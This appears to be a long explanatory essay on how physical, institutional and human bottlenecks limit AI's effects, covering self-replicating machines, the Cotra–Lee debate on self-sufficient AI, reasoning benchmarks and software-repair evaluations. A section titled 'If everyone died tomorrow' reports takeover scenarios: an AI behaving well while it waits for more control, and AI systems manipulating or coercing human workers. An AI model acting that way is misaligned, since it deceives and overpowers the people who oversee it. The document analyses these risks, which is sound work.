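Suppose replacing the heating in a block of flats takes 80 days of design, calculations and paperwork, then 20 days of delivery and installation. If AI does the desk work 100 times faster, that part takes 0.8 days and the whole job drops from 100 days to 20.8, making it 4.8 times faster. An infinitely fast AI would cut the job to 20 days, making it 5 times faster. Once the desk work is down to 0.8 days, speeding it up further can save no more than that, while halving the delivery and installation time would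 save ten days.

The "growth spurt" that Cunningham and colleagues describe in AI research would end for the same reason.

The law's limit holds only if the slow part takes as long as before, and often it doesn't. AI might design heating units that arrive assembled and take five days to fit instead of 20. The whole job would then take 5.8 days, a speed-up of more than 17 times. The size of the slow part today is therefore a poor guide to the final limit, unless something keeps it from shrinking.

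In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) focus on the bottlenecks that slow AI's effects on society. They announced a research organisation, STABL, in November 2026 and explained its outlook with a chart whose axes show how seriously people take AI's power to transform society and how seriously they take the bottlenecks. Many heads of AI companies expect superintelligence to remove the bottlenecks. Some of the industry's harshest critics expect the same, so they concentrate on slowing AI down. Other people treat existing professions and rules as fixed and want AI to fit around them. Kapoor and colleagues take both AI and the bottlenecks seriously, and they think too few people do.

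Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. Enthusiasts say that superintelligence will soon cure nearly all diseases. Sceptics reply that clinical trials take years, however quickly AI finds the drugs. They agree with the sceptics about trials, but think people should also ask whether researchers could do more of the testing in simulation and whether regulators could work differently.

This makes the forecast that change will take decades less certain. The 2025 essay predicted slow change and gave advice about how to treat AI, and the 2026 plan is partly meant to remove the causes of the slowness. If the plan succeeded, change would come sooner than the essay predicted.

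### Keeping people in the loop on purpose

People could also decide to remain one of the bottlenecks. In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, Weston and Foerster (2025), who worked at Meta, want developers to build AI that does research with people rather than without them. They present this as a goal rather than a forecast, and acknowledge that the leading laboratories are aiming at AI that improves itself. Foerster had earlier co-written *The AI Scientist*, a paper about fully automated research, an approach he and Weston now distinguish from their own.

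They propose treating collaboration as a skill like any other. AI became good at writing code after developers put a lot of effort into that skill, so developers should now build benchmarks and training data for working with researchers. The AI would help choose problems, plan experiments and work out why an experiment failed, and people would also learn from it.

Weston and Foerster think that having people and AI do AI research together would be faster and safer than full automation. They expect it to be faster because people and AI are currently good at different things, and past advances took researchers much work and many dead ends. They also think people who take part in every round can steer the research, whereas a system left alone to "solve AI" might settle on a version of the goal that ignores what humans need.

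The argument about speed holds only while people have something to add. Weston and Foerster expect AI to surpass humans on every measure in the long run, and successful collaboration to end in a system that can improve itself. If a researcher's part then took up 20% of the time in each round, the work could speed up at most fivefold, however fast the AI did the rest. A company whose rival had stopped using human researchers would be tempted to do the same. Safety would be the main remaining reason to keep people involved, and competitors would have to agree that it was worth the delay.

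### Machines that make machines

The bottlenecks would matter less if machines could do the physical work as well, including the work of making more machines. The mathematician John von Neumann considered in lectures in 1948 and 1949 what a machine would need in order to copy itself. He imagined one in a stockroom full of spare parts, with a mechanical arm and a memory tape that held a description of the machine. As few as eight types of part would do, four for handling signals and four for structure and movement. The machine works like this:

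1. It reads the tape as instructions, collects the parts and assembles a second machine.
2. It copies the tape symbol by symbol, without acting on it.
3. It puts the copy into the second machine, which can then start on a third.

Using the tape in two ways avoids an endless regress. A tape that contained a full description of itself would also have to describe that description, and so on for ever. Von Neumann's machine doesn't need such a tape, because it copies its tape without interpreting it. If a symbol on the tape changes, the machine's descendants inherit the change, so a population of these machines could evolve. Living cells use DNA in much the same way, though nobody worked out its structure until 1953.

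Machine tools are usually more complicated than the things they make, but von Neumann thought that sufficiently complex machines could build others more complex than themselves. Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 5* quotes his claim that there is a "critical size" of complexity, below which machines that build machines degenerate and above which the process "can become explosive". His argument applies to anything that builds, and Good later made a similar one about intelligence.

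Von Neumann's stockroom leaves out most of industry, because the machine finds its parts ready-made and never has to replace a worn bearing. In 1980 a NASA summer study tried to design a factory on the Moon that would make its own parts from lunar soil and then build more factories. The designers planned mirrors to melt the soil, robots to cast the parts and carts to move things. Computer chips were harder, and although the designers sketched a machine for making them, they thought it might be more practical to ship them from Earth.

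### How long until AI needs nobody?

Cotra has proposed self-sufficient AI as a milestone for forecasters. A population of AI systems would reach it once it could keep copying itself indefinitely without people. At first it might only make its software more efficient, so that more copies fit on the same chips. Eventually it would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and build power plants to run them. Even to stay the same size, it would have to keep repairing everything it ran on.

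*How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* is a debate between Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, who has written for years about self-driving cars and other robots. Cotra thinks it more likely than not that AI will stop needing humans within ten years. Lee puts the chance at under 10% within twenty years. His median forecast is fifty years, and he sees a 10% or 20% chance that it never happens.

Lee is cautious partly because he once expected delivery robots to spread faster than they did. Six years earlier, he had gone to George Mason University to see Starship's robots, wheeled boxes that delivered lunch at four miles an hour, and wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. Starship is now far bigger, but its robots still aren't everywhere. Lee couldn't say exactly why, since they worked well. He suspected that they needed to be more reliable and easier to repair, that people still had to maintain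 them, and that delivering lunch made little money.

### Robots that break down

Cotra thinks humanoid robots are held back more by their brains than by their bodies. Manufacturers already make thousands or tens of thousands a year, and better AI could make those robots useful. Lee thinks the bodies aren't good enough either. A human hand is full of touch sensors and can pick up an object without crushing it, which is harder for robots than dancing. Dexterity tests can settle part of this disagreement, but Lee considers durability just as important. He describes a prototype that might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on its battery and need repairs after a few days, whereas a human body can work for decades and heal injuries such as a cut finger.

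Cotra asked whether forecasters should simply extrapolate once everyone agreed that robot bodies were good enough and production was doubling every year. Lee accepted this for manufacturing, where costs fall predictably as output grows, but not for repair. A robot that has to go back to the factory every week because an elbow motor has worn out won't pay for itself.

The number of robots at work depends on how long they last as well as on how many are made. If manufacturers made 10,000 robots in the first year and doubled production every year, they would have made about 10 million after ten years. All 10 million would be working if none had broken down, but only about 5 million would be if each lasted a year, and about 100,000 if each lasted a week and nobody repaired it.

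Repairs would raise that last number, but in a self-sufficient system robots would have to do them. Suppose a robot works for seven days between breakdowns, and each repair takes one robot-day, including the work of making the spare parts. A seventh of all robot labour then goes on repairs. If each repair takes seven robot-days, the robots can do nothing but repair each other, and if it takes longer, their numbers shrink. A population of robots therefore has a critical durability as well as von Neumann's critical complexity.

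Cotra wanted to know why robot hands are bad before drawing conclusions from that. Perhaps engineers could build an excellent hand for $100 million, and nobody has because it wouldn't pay. In that case, more production might bring the cost down. She also thought AI might not need conventional robots. Very intelligent systems could direct people and robots in laboratory research until they had small, partly biological machines that copied themselves. Lee didn't rule this out, but thought it could take decades. He said that aircraft are in some ways far more sophisticated than birds, yet nobody is close to building a machine that can land on a branch and is as energy efficient as a bird.

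Lee, in turn, conceded that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could still do most tasks if people redesigned the world's machines with bigger knobs.

### Knowledge that no textbook holds

Lee also doubts that AI would know enough to run a chip plant. He imagined everyone in the semiconductor industry vanishing but leaving the machines and textbooks behind, and thought the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants. Thousands of people in Taiwan know things like which settings prevent a particular problem on a particular machine, and much of this knowledge is tacit.

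Cotra had two answers. Companies will train AI on what those workers do, because automating that work would be profitable. AI systems may also become good enough at learning to manage without such training. They would read the textbooks for an unfamiliar task, do it badly at first and improve by trial and error.

Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, thought the profit motive was strong, since the plants can't meet the demand for AI chips and new ones struggle to find trained staff. Lee agreed that more plants would be profitable but wasn't sure automation was the way to get them. He supposed the plants had already automated most of the routine work. They still need people with very specific knowledge to be there when machines break, possibly in the middle of the night.

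Lee's story is more persuasive about a sudden loss than about a gradual handover. The experts in it vanish overnight, but Cotra expects AI to work beside them for ten years first. If companies recorded what the experts do, much of their knowledge would outlast them. But the recordings might well miss faults that come up only once in several years. For those, the AI would need Cotra's second answer, trial and error, which uses up wafers and time in a chip plant.

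### Somebody at the mine

The jobs that remain after automation are also spread across thousands of places. Lee mentioned mining, logging, climbing telephone poles to replace cables, and crawling under buildings to connect them. A robot may be able to do 99% of such a job, but a person has to be on site for the other 1%. If a material comes from a mine in Chile, somebody has to be at that mine.

For this reason Lee expects companies to prefer specialised machines for a long time. A robot bolted to the factory floor is cheaper, tougher and easier to repair than a humanoid, and it needs only a worker to put a box of parts beside it. Such factories could become 95% or 99% automatic and still be no closer to running without people.

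Collier asked about the thousands of components further up the supply chain, where companies have less reason to automate. Cotra replied that general-purpose robots would deal with them. Programmers once automated arithmetic and chess with separate, specialized methods. Language models then learned to write code, hold conversations and answer history questions around the same time, because developers trained them on a very wide range of text. Cotra expects physical skills to follow the same pattern, which would let one kind of robot work in mines, on telephone poles and in crawl spaces.

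The central disagreement is probably whether training on many physical tasks makes robots competent at tasks they haven't practised. If it does, scattered jobs are no great obstacle; otherwise, each one needs its own machine or worker.

Cotra and Lee also considered a weaker milestone, in which AI does all the planning and people with cameras and earpieces carry out its instructions. Lee thought this would be possible at least a decade before full self-sufficiency, if people were willing to accept it. Cotra wondered whether a few thousand people might be enough once there were millions of robots. Lee thought it would take far more, perhaps tens of millions. Cotra guesses that sustaining AI today takes tens of millions of people. She would like someone to count them across the whole chain of production and then track how the number changes.

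Institutions hardly came up in the debate, but Cotra had dealt with them in her earlier post. Once AI can run its own production, she doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay its use within the AI industry by more than a couple of years. The industry is keen on new technology and lightly regulated, and an AI company could buy up suppliers that were slow to automate. Her argument seems right for chip design but is harder to believe for mines and power stations, which need permits whoever owns them.

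### If everyone died tomorrow

An AI that still needed people for repairs could not last long without them. According to Astral Codex Ten's *How Could AI Kill All Humans?*, if an AI killed everybody without a plan, the power plants would stop, the data centres would shut down, and the AI would stop running. A data centre with its own solar panels might last longer, until a cooling pump seized and nobody came to replace it. Butler made the same point about steam engines in 1863.

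This protects people only from an AI whose goals require it to keep running. Astral Codex Ten points out that an AI with no interest in its own survival could release a biological weapon anyway, though the blog considers such goals unlikely. An AI that did need to survive could wait, behaving well while companies gave it more and more of the world's work, until few jobs still needed a person.

Taking control is also different from killing everyone. Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly take over the world and keep control while people still did essential physical work for them. The systems could manipulate or coerce those people, perhaps in secret. Human rulers have always depended on others to grow their food and repair their homes, and this dependence alone has seldom removed them from power.

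Tens of millions of workers would be hard to coerce and could shut the system down by staying at home. But if AI needed only a few thousand workers, or a few hundred, Cotra thinks it might be able to find enough willing people or force enough unwilling ones.

Takeover could therefore come well before self-sufficiency. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, sees a risk that an out-of-control swarm of AI systems could try to overthrow a government as early as 2027, and might succeed. Cotra's forecast for self-sufficient AI extends to 2036, so AI systems might be in charge for most of a decade while still depending on people for physical work such as replacing pumps.

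## Whether engineering well requires understanding

How long AI systems will need people to repair things depends partly on how well these systems handle faults that no manual describes. Critics such as Bender and Koller predict that a machine without understanding will fail on such faults, however well it handles familiar ones. Researchers have tested versions of this prediction, mostly with puzzles and mathematics, because a puzzle can be new to everyone and a computer can check the answer.

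"Understanding" has several meanings in these arguments, and one test rarely measures all of them. A mechanic who understands pumps can cope with new faults, uses a mental model of a pump to predict what will happen if someone closes a valve, and knows what the word "valve" means. Searle thought no program could know what a word means merely by running. Experiments can measure how well a machine copes with new faults, and can look for a working model inside it. They can't settle whether Searle was right, because his Chinese room argument already allows the program's answers to be perfect.

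### Puzzles that grow

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) investigated whether models that reason before they answer had learned to solve problems or had only seen similar ones. They first looked at the AIME, an American mathematics competition. People did better on the 2025 exams than on those from 2024, but the models did worse, which suggests that the 2024 questions had leaked into their training data. The researchers therefore switched to four puzzles that they could make larger without changing the rules.

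In the Tower of Hanoi, a stack of discs has to move from one peg to another, one disc at a time, and no disc may sit on a smaller one. With n discs this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five discs and 255 for eight. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model from early 2025, solved the five-disc puzzle almost every time and the eight-disc puzzle almost never. On all four puzzles, the other reasoning models also began to fail almost every time once the puzzle reached a certain size. Near that size, the models began to write less reasoning, although they were well below their length limit. When the researchers put the solution method in the prompt, so that a model only had to carry it out, it still failed at about the same size.

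Lawsen (2025) replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which Claude Opus mostly wrote. Some of the puzzles had no solution. In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there. Six pairs can't cross in a three-seat boat, but the researchers marked models wrong for failing to do it. Lawsen also thought that models were cutting long answers short. One had written that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". When Lawsen instead asked for a short program to print all 32,767 moves of the 15-disc Tower of Hanoi solution, the models nearly always got it right, though Lawsen ran only a few trials.

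Shojaee and colleagues dropped the impossible crossings and the largest towers but defended the main result. With eight discs, the first wrong move came at around move 40 of 255, long before a model could reach its output limit. Lawsen had conceded that the limit would not be a problem until 12 or 13 discs. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) reports a rerun in which no model's output was cut off. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) retested both puzzles and found that models could take more than 100 pairs across the river once the puzzles were solvable, but still had trouble at about eight discs. The crossing is less impressive than it sounds, because with four seats, two pairs can cross and one pair can bring the boat back, over and over.

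The models must have become less reliable at each move as the tower grew. Longer solutions give more chances for error, but that alone doesn't explain the results very well. A model that solves 99% of five-disc puzzles and makes errors equally often per move on larger ones would still solve about 92% of eight-disc puzzles.

Engineers have found a way to complete a long task without errors using an unreliable language model. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), Meyerson and colleagues used a small model to solve a 20-disc Tower of Hanoi puzzle, which takes more than a million moves. They told the model the method, asked for one move at a time and had several copies vote on each move. The researchers' procedure supplied the reliability that the model lacked.

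The Tower of Hanoi is a poor test of coping with the unforeseen because its solution is in many computing textbooks. Lawsen's models may have recalled the program for the same reason. The puzzle is a better test of whether a system can keep a working model accurate over hundreds of steps, which the models tested in 2025 could not do. A defender of the models can reply that few people could recite 255 moves without paper, and that an engineer would write the program. Shojaee and colleagues compare this to a student who wants to use software in a calculus exam, and they cite the Chinese room to explain why good use of tools doesn't prove comprehension. They have a point about comprehension, but the landlord in the pump trial would let the machine use any tools.

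### Familiar problems with a twist

Researchers can also take a problem that a model gets right and change it slightly. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh and other Apple researchers did this with primary-school word problems. Changing the names and numbers lowered scores a little, and adding an irrelevant remark lowered them by up to 65%. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The total is 190, but some models subtracted the five smaller kiwis.

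A person who made that mistake would seem to be matching the problem to a type in which "but five of them" usually means "subtract five". Such remarks affected reasoning models less, but still affected them.

*MATH-Perturb* (2025), by Huang and colleagues, is closer to the case of the sealed pump, where the usual test no longer works. They made two versions of each of 279 hard competition problems. Both versions made similarly small changes to the text, but the original method of solution still worked in one and failed in the other. On the harder versions, where the method failed, the accuracy of o1-mini, an early reasoning model, fell by about 16 percentage points. Models often applied the method they had learned without checking that it still fitted.

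Wu and colleagues had tried something similar with programs in *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023). They asked GPT-4 what various programs would print if Python numbered the items in a list from one instead of zero. GPT-4 did much worse than with ordinary Python, even though it could answer simple questions about the new rule. People also slip when a habit stops applying, such as when they switch programming languages, but most of these tests didn't measure people on the same changes.

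These results bear on how well machines cope with the unforeseen, and they partly support the critics. But even o1-mini still solved most of the rewritten problems, and a system that only recited answers would have failed nearly all of them. The models in these studies are also old by now. A more recent test uses problems that have no familiar version for the machine to recall.

### Games without instructions

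ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 small video games that the ARC Prize Foundation made, based on François Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficient learning. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the aim. The player has to find out what the keys do, guess what counts as winning and plan how to get there. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The designers left out words, numbers and cultural hints such as green for "go", and avoided copying existing games.

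*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the test, explains the scoring. If a typical successful human needs *h* moves for a level and the machine needs *a* moves, the machine scores (*h* ÷ *a*)², with a small bonus for beating the human. A machine that takes twice as many moves as the human therefore scores 25%. The fifth level of a game counts five times as much as the first. The foundation says people can solve every game, meaning that at least two out of ten members of the public finished each one on their first try.

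In March 2026 the best score by a leading model was 0.5%. A machine that completed only the easy first level of each game, at human speed, would have scored 6.7%, so these models made very little progress in the games.

| 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | |
| Spring | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% |
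| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The spring figure comes from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, and the November ones from an ARC Prize announcement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

On the standard setup, the model carries only its written notes from one move to the next. A mechanic who forgot his reasoning after each step would also do badly. The adapted setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses the history when it gets long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model had got past the first level on the official setup. With the two settings on, GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on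 ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepted such settings as fair because OpenAI hadn't developed them for this test and any customer can use them.

GPT-6 Astra finished the games and also learned them quickly. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, on the adapted setup, Astra used fewer moves than the median successful human on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected machines to keep needing far more exploration than people even after they could win. Astra kept notes in a shorthand it made up for each game, recording which control did what and which moves had to come next. In another trial, where it could run its own code, it worked much as an engineer would on an unfamiliar machine. It wrote a route-finder for a maze, added rules for combat when it met guards, modelled the patrols when they moved, and checked its predictions against what happened.

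The standard run was expensive, at about $26,000 for 55 games, or some $475 a game, while the human players cost about $13 plus a small bonus. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra's perfect run on the adapted setup cost about $75 a game.

The simple prediction that machines will fail on unfamiliar problems was wrong here. Critics can still question how unfamiliar the games were. A company could generate millions of similar games and train on them, and *ARC-AGI-3* gives a reason to suspect that something like this happened with the two earlier versions of the test. When Gemini 3 Deep Think was given one of the old puzzles as numbers, it wrote "Green (3)" in its reasoning. The prompt hadn't mentioned colours, but 3 stands for green in those puzzles. The foundation deliberately made the new version's private games unlike the public ones, which makes this explanation less plausible but doesn't rule it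 out.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of language models, called the results impressive in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026). He had argued for years that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world, and Astra's notes looked to him like such models. He thought the key question was how robust the ability is, and expected Astra to have trouble with open-ended tasks in the real world. ARC Prize agrees that the games are small and predictable and have fixed goals. A game also shows the player when a level is complete, whereas a customer's wishes are harder to discover by trial and error. Mowshowitz finds GPT-6.2 Astra excellent at very hard problems but poor at working out what the user wanted.

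### Looking for a model inside the model

Astra's notes are part of its output, so they don't show how it arrived at its moves. Other researchers have looked at the numbers inside a network while it runs. In an early experiment, *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li and colleagues trained a small network only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, with no description of the board. They then trained a second program, called a probe, to predict the positions of the discs from the network's internal numbers, and its predictions were very accurate. Because a probe could be picking up a pattern that the network never uses, they also changed the internal numbers to represent a position with one disc flipped. The network then began to predict moves that would be legal in the altered position.

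Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) applies the same kind of test to a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, and one of its cases resembles fault-finding. The researchers described a pregnant patient with high blood pressure, a headache and pain under the ribs, and asked the model which other symptom a doctor should ask about. The model suggested disturbed vision. Before it answered, patterns representing pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, became active inside it, though the prompt never named the condition. When the researchers suppressed those patterns, the model chose a symptom that fitted a different illness. It had apparently identified a likely cause and then chosen a question to test it, as the mechanic did by trying the pump's shaft.

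The same research found that the model adds 36 and 59 by estimating the rough size of the answer while separately working out the last digit. When it was asked how it had done the sum, its answer described the school method of carrying the one. A machine's account of how it made a repair may be equally unreliable. The researchers' method for tracing the model's steps also gave them a satisfying picture for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

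Sometimes a network predicts accurately even though its internal model is wrong. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and colleagues trained a network on the orbits of simulated planets until it predicted their positions almost perfectly. They then trained it further to predict the forces on the planets, and looked for a formula that matched its answers. The formula made no physical sense, and it changed depending on which solar systems they sampled. The network had learned to predict orbits without learning gravity, rather like the imaginary computer that keeps adding epicycles.

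These experiments suggest that whether a machine has a working model varies from case to case. They are evidence that a system trained only on text or lists of moves can contain more than associations between symbols. Searle could accept all the results and still deny that the machines understand anything, because the man in his Chinese room might keep a chart of the Othello board and update it by rule without knowing that it showed a board. The orbit experiment matters more to an engineer, because a network with the wrong model can pass every test on familiar cases and still go wrong when somebody changes the design.

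### A hypothesis that turned out false

None of this required a machine to discover anything people didn't already know. But in October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each released an AI-made refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which theoretical computer scientists had relied on for about 25 years.

The exponential time hypothesis concerns a problem called 3-SAT, which can be pictured as a panel of switches with a list of conditions. Each condition names three switches and a position for each, and is met if at least one of the three is in its named position. The task is to find out whether any setting of the panel meets every condition. A panel of 100 switches has about 10³⁰ settings. Clever methods avoid trying them all. But as Cook (2026) explains in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, the hypothesis held that the work still grows exponentially in the worst case, so that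 each extra switch multiplies it by at least some fixed factor. If that factor were only 1.1, a hundred more switches would mean nearly 14,000 times as much work.

Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents a method for which no such factor exists. The exponent o(n) grows more slowly than n, so the proportional increase in running time from adding one more switch shrinks towards zero as the panel gets larger. The method also counts all the settings that work. It is still slower than polynomial time, which would settle the P versus NP question, and a result about very large panels may not speed up any program in use today. But hundreds of papers had assumed that no such method was possible. According to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*, OpenAI's model found its proof on 16 October and verified it the next day in Lean, a language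 for checking proofs.

Lean has a small core program that checks that each step of a proof follows from the basic axioms. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, programmers have written versions of that core in several languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to be in the others. Lean checks proofs without understanding them, which is how Hartree thought all computers worked, and mathematicians trust it for that reason.

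The result bears on originality, and therefore on Lovelace's claim that a machine can't anticipate any truth. The models can't have copied the answer from their training data, because nobody had found it and most experts believed the opposite. A critic can reply that people chose the question, and that Lean gave the models an exact way to tell a correct proof from a wrong one. The ARC Prize Foundation had argued in March that AI reasoning works wherever a model knows the subject well and can get exact feedback. Theoretical computer science meets both conditions. Agents have done much worse at open-ended research, where they have no such feedback on their results.

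Russell Impagliazzo, who helped formulate the hypothesis, was uneasy for another reason. According to The News' *AI models challenge one of Computer Science's biggest assumptions*, he would have preferred a human to find the proof and explain the thinking behind it. Ramamohan Paturi, who also helped formulate the hypothesis, was surprised but still thinks human creativity is central to guiding research. The site where Anthropic posted its proof labels each paper by how well people understand it, and labels this one "some parts". People can still rely on the theorem because Lean has checked every line of the proof. A landlord with a machine-designed pump would have no such guarantee, and when the pump broke, the person repairing it would want to know why it had worked.

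## How well AI builds and repairs software

AI companies have put more effort into programming than into any other kind of engineering, and researchers have measured the results more thoroughly. Programmers can also undo a bad repair more easily than a heating mechanic can, because they can usually restore the previous version of the program in seconds.

### From complaint to accepted patch

A patch is a change to a program that fixes a fault. Suppose a tenant complains that the billing program charged £620 for January instead of the £600 monthly rent. An agent would follow its usual loop of reproducing the fault, finding the line that caused it, proposing a patch and running the tests. After reproducing the fault, it would normally write a new test that fails as long as the bill is wrong, because the older tests didn't catch the mistake. Once every test passes, someone else, usually a person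 who maintains the program, reviews the patch and accepts it, rejects it or asks for changes.

Researchers were automating parts of this long before language models. One kind of tool locates faults by recording which lines of the program run during each test. It then gives every line a suspicion score, for example with the Ochiai formula:

score = f ÷ √(F × (f + p))

F is the number of failing tests, f is the number of those that run the line, and p is the number of passing tests that run it. If one test fails, a line that runs only in that test scores 1. A line that also runs in eight passing tests scores 1 ÷ √9, or about 0.33, so the tool checks it later. Agents can use such tools, but they mostly search and read the code, as a programmer would.

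GenProg, a repair program from 2009, also wrote patches. It deleted, copied and swapped lines more or less at random and kept the variants that passed the most tests. Its developers later reported that it had repaired 55 of 105 bugs in real programs. In 2015 Martin Rinard and colleagues at MIT checked those repairs and found that only two were correct. Many of the others stopped the failure by removing the part of the program that failed.

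### A wrong patch that passes every test

Language models write far more sensible patches than GenProg did, but weak tests can let their mistakes through as well. In the billing program, tenants pay for the days they lived in the flat. Here are the faulty line and two possible patches, written in Python:

```python
def bill(rent, days, month_length):
    return rent * days / 30              # the fault

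def bill(rent, days, month_length):
    return rent * min(days, 30) / 30     # first patch

def bill(rent, days, month_length):
    return rent * days / month_length    # second patch
```

The first patch never charges anyone for more than 30 days. Suppose the program has tests only for the first three cases in this table:

| Case | Tested? | Correct bill | Before the repair | First patch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
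| All of April | Yes | £600 | £600 | £600 |
| Half of April | Yes | £300 | £300 | £300 |
| All of January | Yes | £600 | £620 | £600 |
| All of February | No | £600 | £560 | £560 |
| January except the last day | No | £580.65 | £600 | £600 |

The first patch passes every test and resolves the complaint, but the landlord still loses £40 on every flat each February. The second patch gets all five cases right. Someone reading the first patch would probably ask why it contains the number 30. A test for February would also catch the mistake, but someone would have to think of writing it.

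### What benchmark scores measure

Most published scores for software repair come from SWE-bench, which appeared in 2023, and its successors. Each SWE-bench task starts from a real report filed with one of 12 open-source Python projects. The agent gets the report and the code as it stood before the project's programmers addressed the report. The agent's code is then run against the tests that came with the programmers' own fix, which the agent hasn't seen, and against older tests that check whether anything else broke.

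SWE-bench Verified, the version that developers quote most, has 500 problems that people checked for fairness. In early 2025 the best models solved 40% to 52% of them, according to METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). Claude Mythos Preview reached 93.9% in April 2026. A commenter on the LessWrong discussion *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* hadn't been sure that a score that high was possible.

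OpenAI no longer trusts this benchmark or its successor, SWE-Bench Pro. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the older benchmark had design flaws and that some of its material had leaked into training data. SWE-Bench Pro has longer, more realistic tasks, and the best score on its 731 public ones rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then screened the tasks automatically and asked five experienced engineers to review each task this flagged. It estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

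Some of the tests rejected correct solutions over details missing from the instructions. Others checked so little that an incomplete repair could pass. The engineers marked 249 tasks as broken, which leaves 482 sound ones. A score of 80.3% means 587 passes, so a model with that score must have passed at least 105 broken tasks, even if it solved every sound one. Lenient tests can't explain all of these, because the engineers considered leniency the main flaw in only about 69 tasks. The model may have guessed the missing details, or its training data may have included the original fixes.

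### What maintainers would accept

METR checked whether patches that pass the tests would also satisfy the people who maintain the programs. It recruited four maintainers from three SWE-bench projects to review 296 patches by five AI models and 47 by people, without telling them whether a person or a machine had written each one. The projects had originally accepted all 47 human patches, but the maintainers approved only 68% of them.

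METR therefore measured models against the 68%, so a model scored 50% if the maintainers approved 34% of its patches. The rejection rate of roughly half given earlier includes this correction. The maintainers often objected to the quality of the code, for example because it was long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. But some patches broke other parts of the program, and some didn't fix the reported fault, as with the February bill.

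Each model had only one attempt, which put it at a disadvantage, because programmers normally revise a patch after a reviewer comments on it. METR thinks that better instructions could remove many of the problems and doesn't claim to have found a lasting limit. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, and its main improvement over Claude Opus 4 was in code quality. The rejection rate is therefore weak evidence about the models of late 2026, but it shows how far a test score can exceed the share of usable repairs.

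### Tasks measured in hours

Percentage scores also stop distinguishing between models as they get close to 100%. METR's time horizons use human working time instead. METR pays skilled people to attempt each task, with bonuses for speed or success. As *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* explains, the length of a task is the geometric mean of the times taken by those who succeed. Each model then tries each task about eight times, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, and METR fits a curve to the results. The curve has this form:

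chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^k)

Here t is the time a task takes a human, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and k sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model has a 50% chance of success, so a model with a 16-hour horizon fails half the time on tasks that take a person about two working days. If k is 1, that model has an 80% chance of completing a four-hour task and a 20% chance of completing a 64-hour one.

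GPT-2, from 2019, had a time horizon of two seconds. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 50 minutes in early 2025, and METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more in March 2026. Between those last two models, the horizon doubled about every three months. METR originally estimated a doubling every seven months for models from 2019 to early 2025. The LessWrong post *METR Time Horizons* calculates a doubling time of about three and a half months for models from 2024 and 2025. It predicts that the faster pace will end in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of computing budgets.

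METR can say only "16 hours or more" because it is running out of long enough tasks. Most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less. METR added longer ones in January 2026, but its *Progress Report* (2026) already describes the expanded set as nearly saturated. More recently, METR has warned that the capabilities relevant to AI research are "getting harder to measure".

Commenters on the LessWrong post noticed that the horizon at 50% success jumped for Claude Opus 4.6, while the horizon at 80% success stayed close to its earlier trend. Some of the jump may therefore be noise. One commenter pointed out that users need a high success rate when failures have serious consequences or are hard to detect, and that failures in programming are usually fairly minor and fairly easy to detect. A programmer with good tests and a backup can use an agent that fails half the time.

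### Programmers working with AI

Capable AI agents don't necessarily make programmers faster. In early 2025 METR ran a trial with 16 experienced developers, who supplied 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well. For each task, METR randomly allowed or prohibited the use of AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%.

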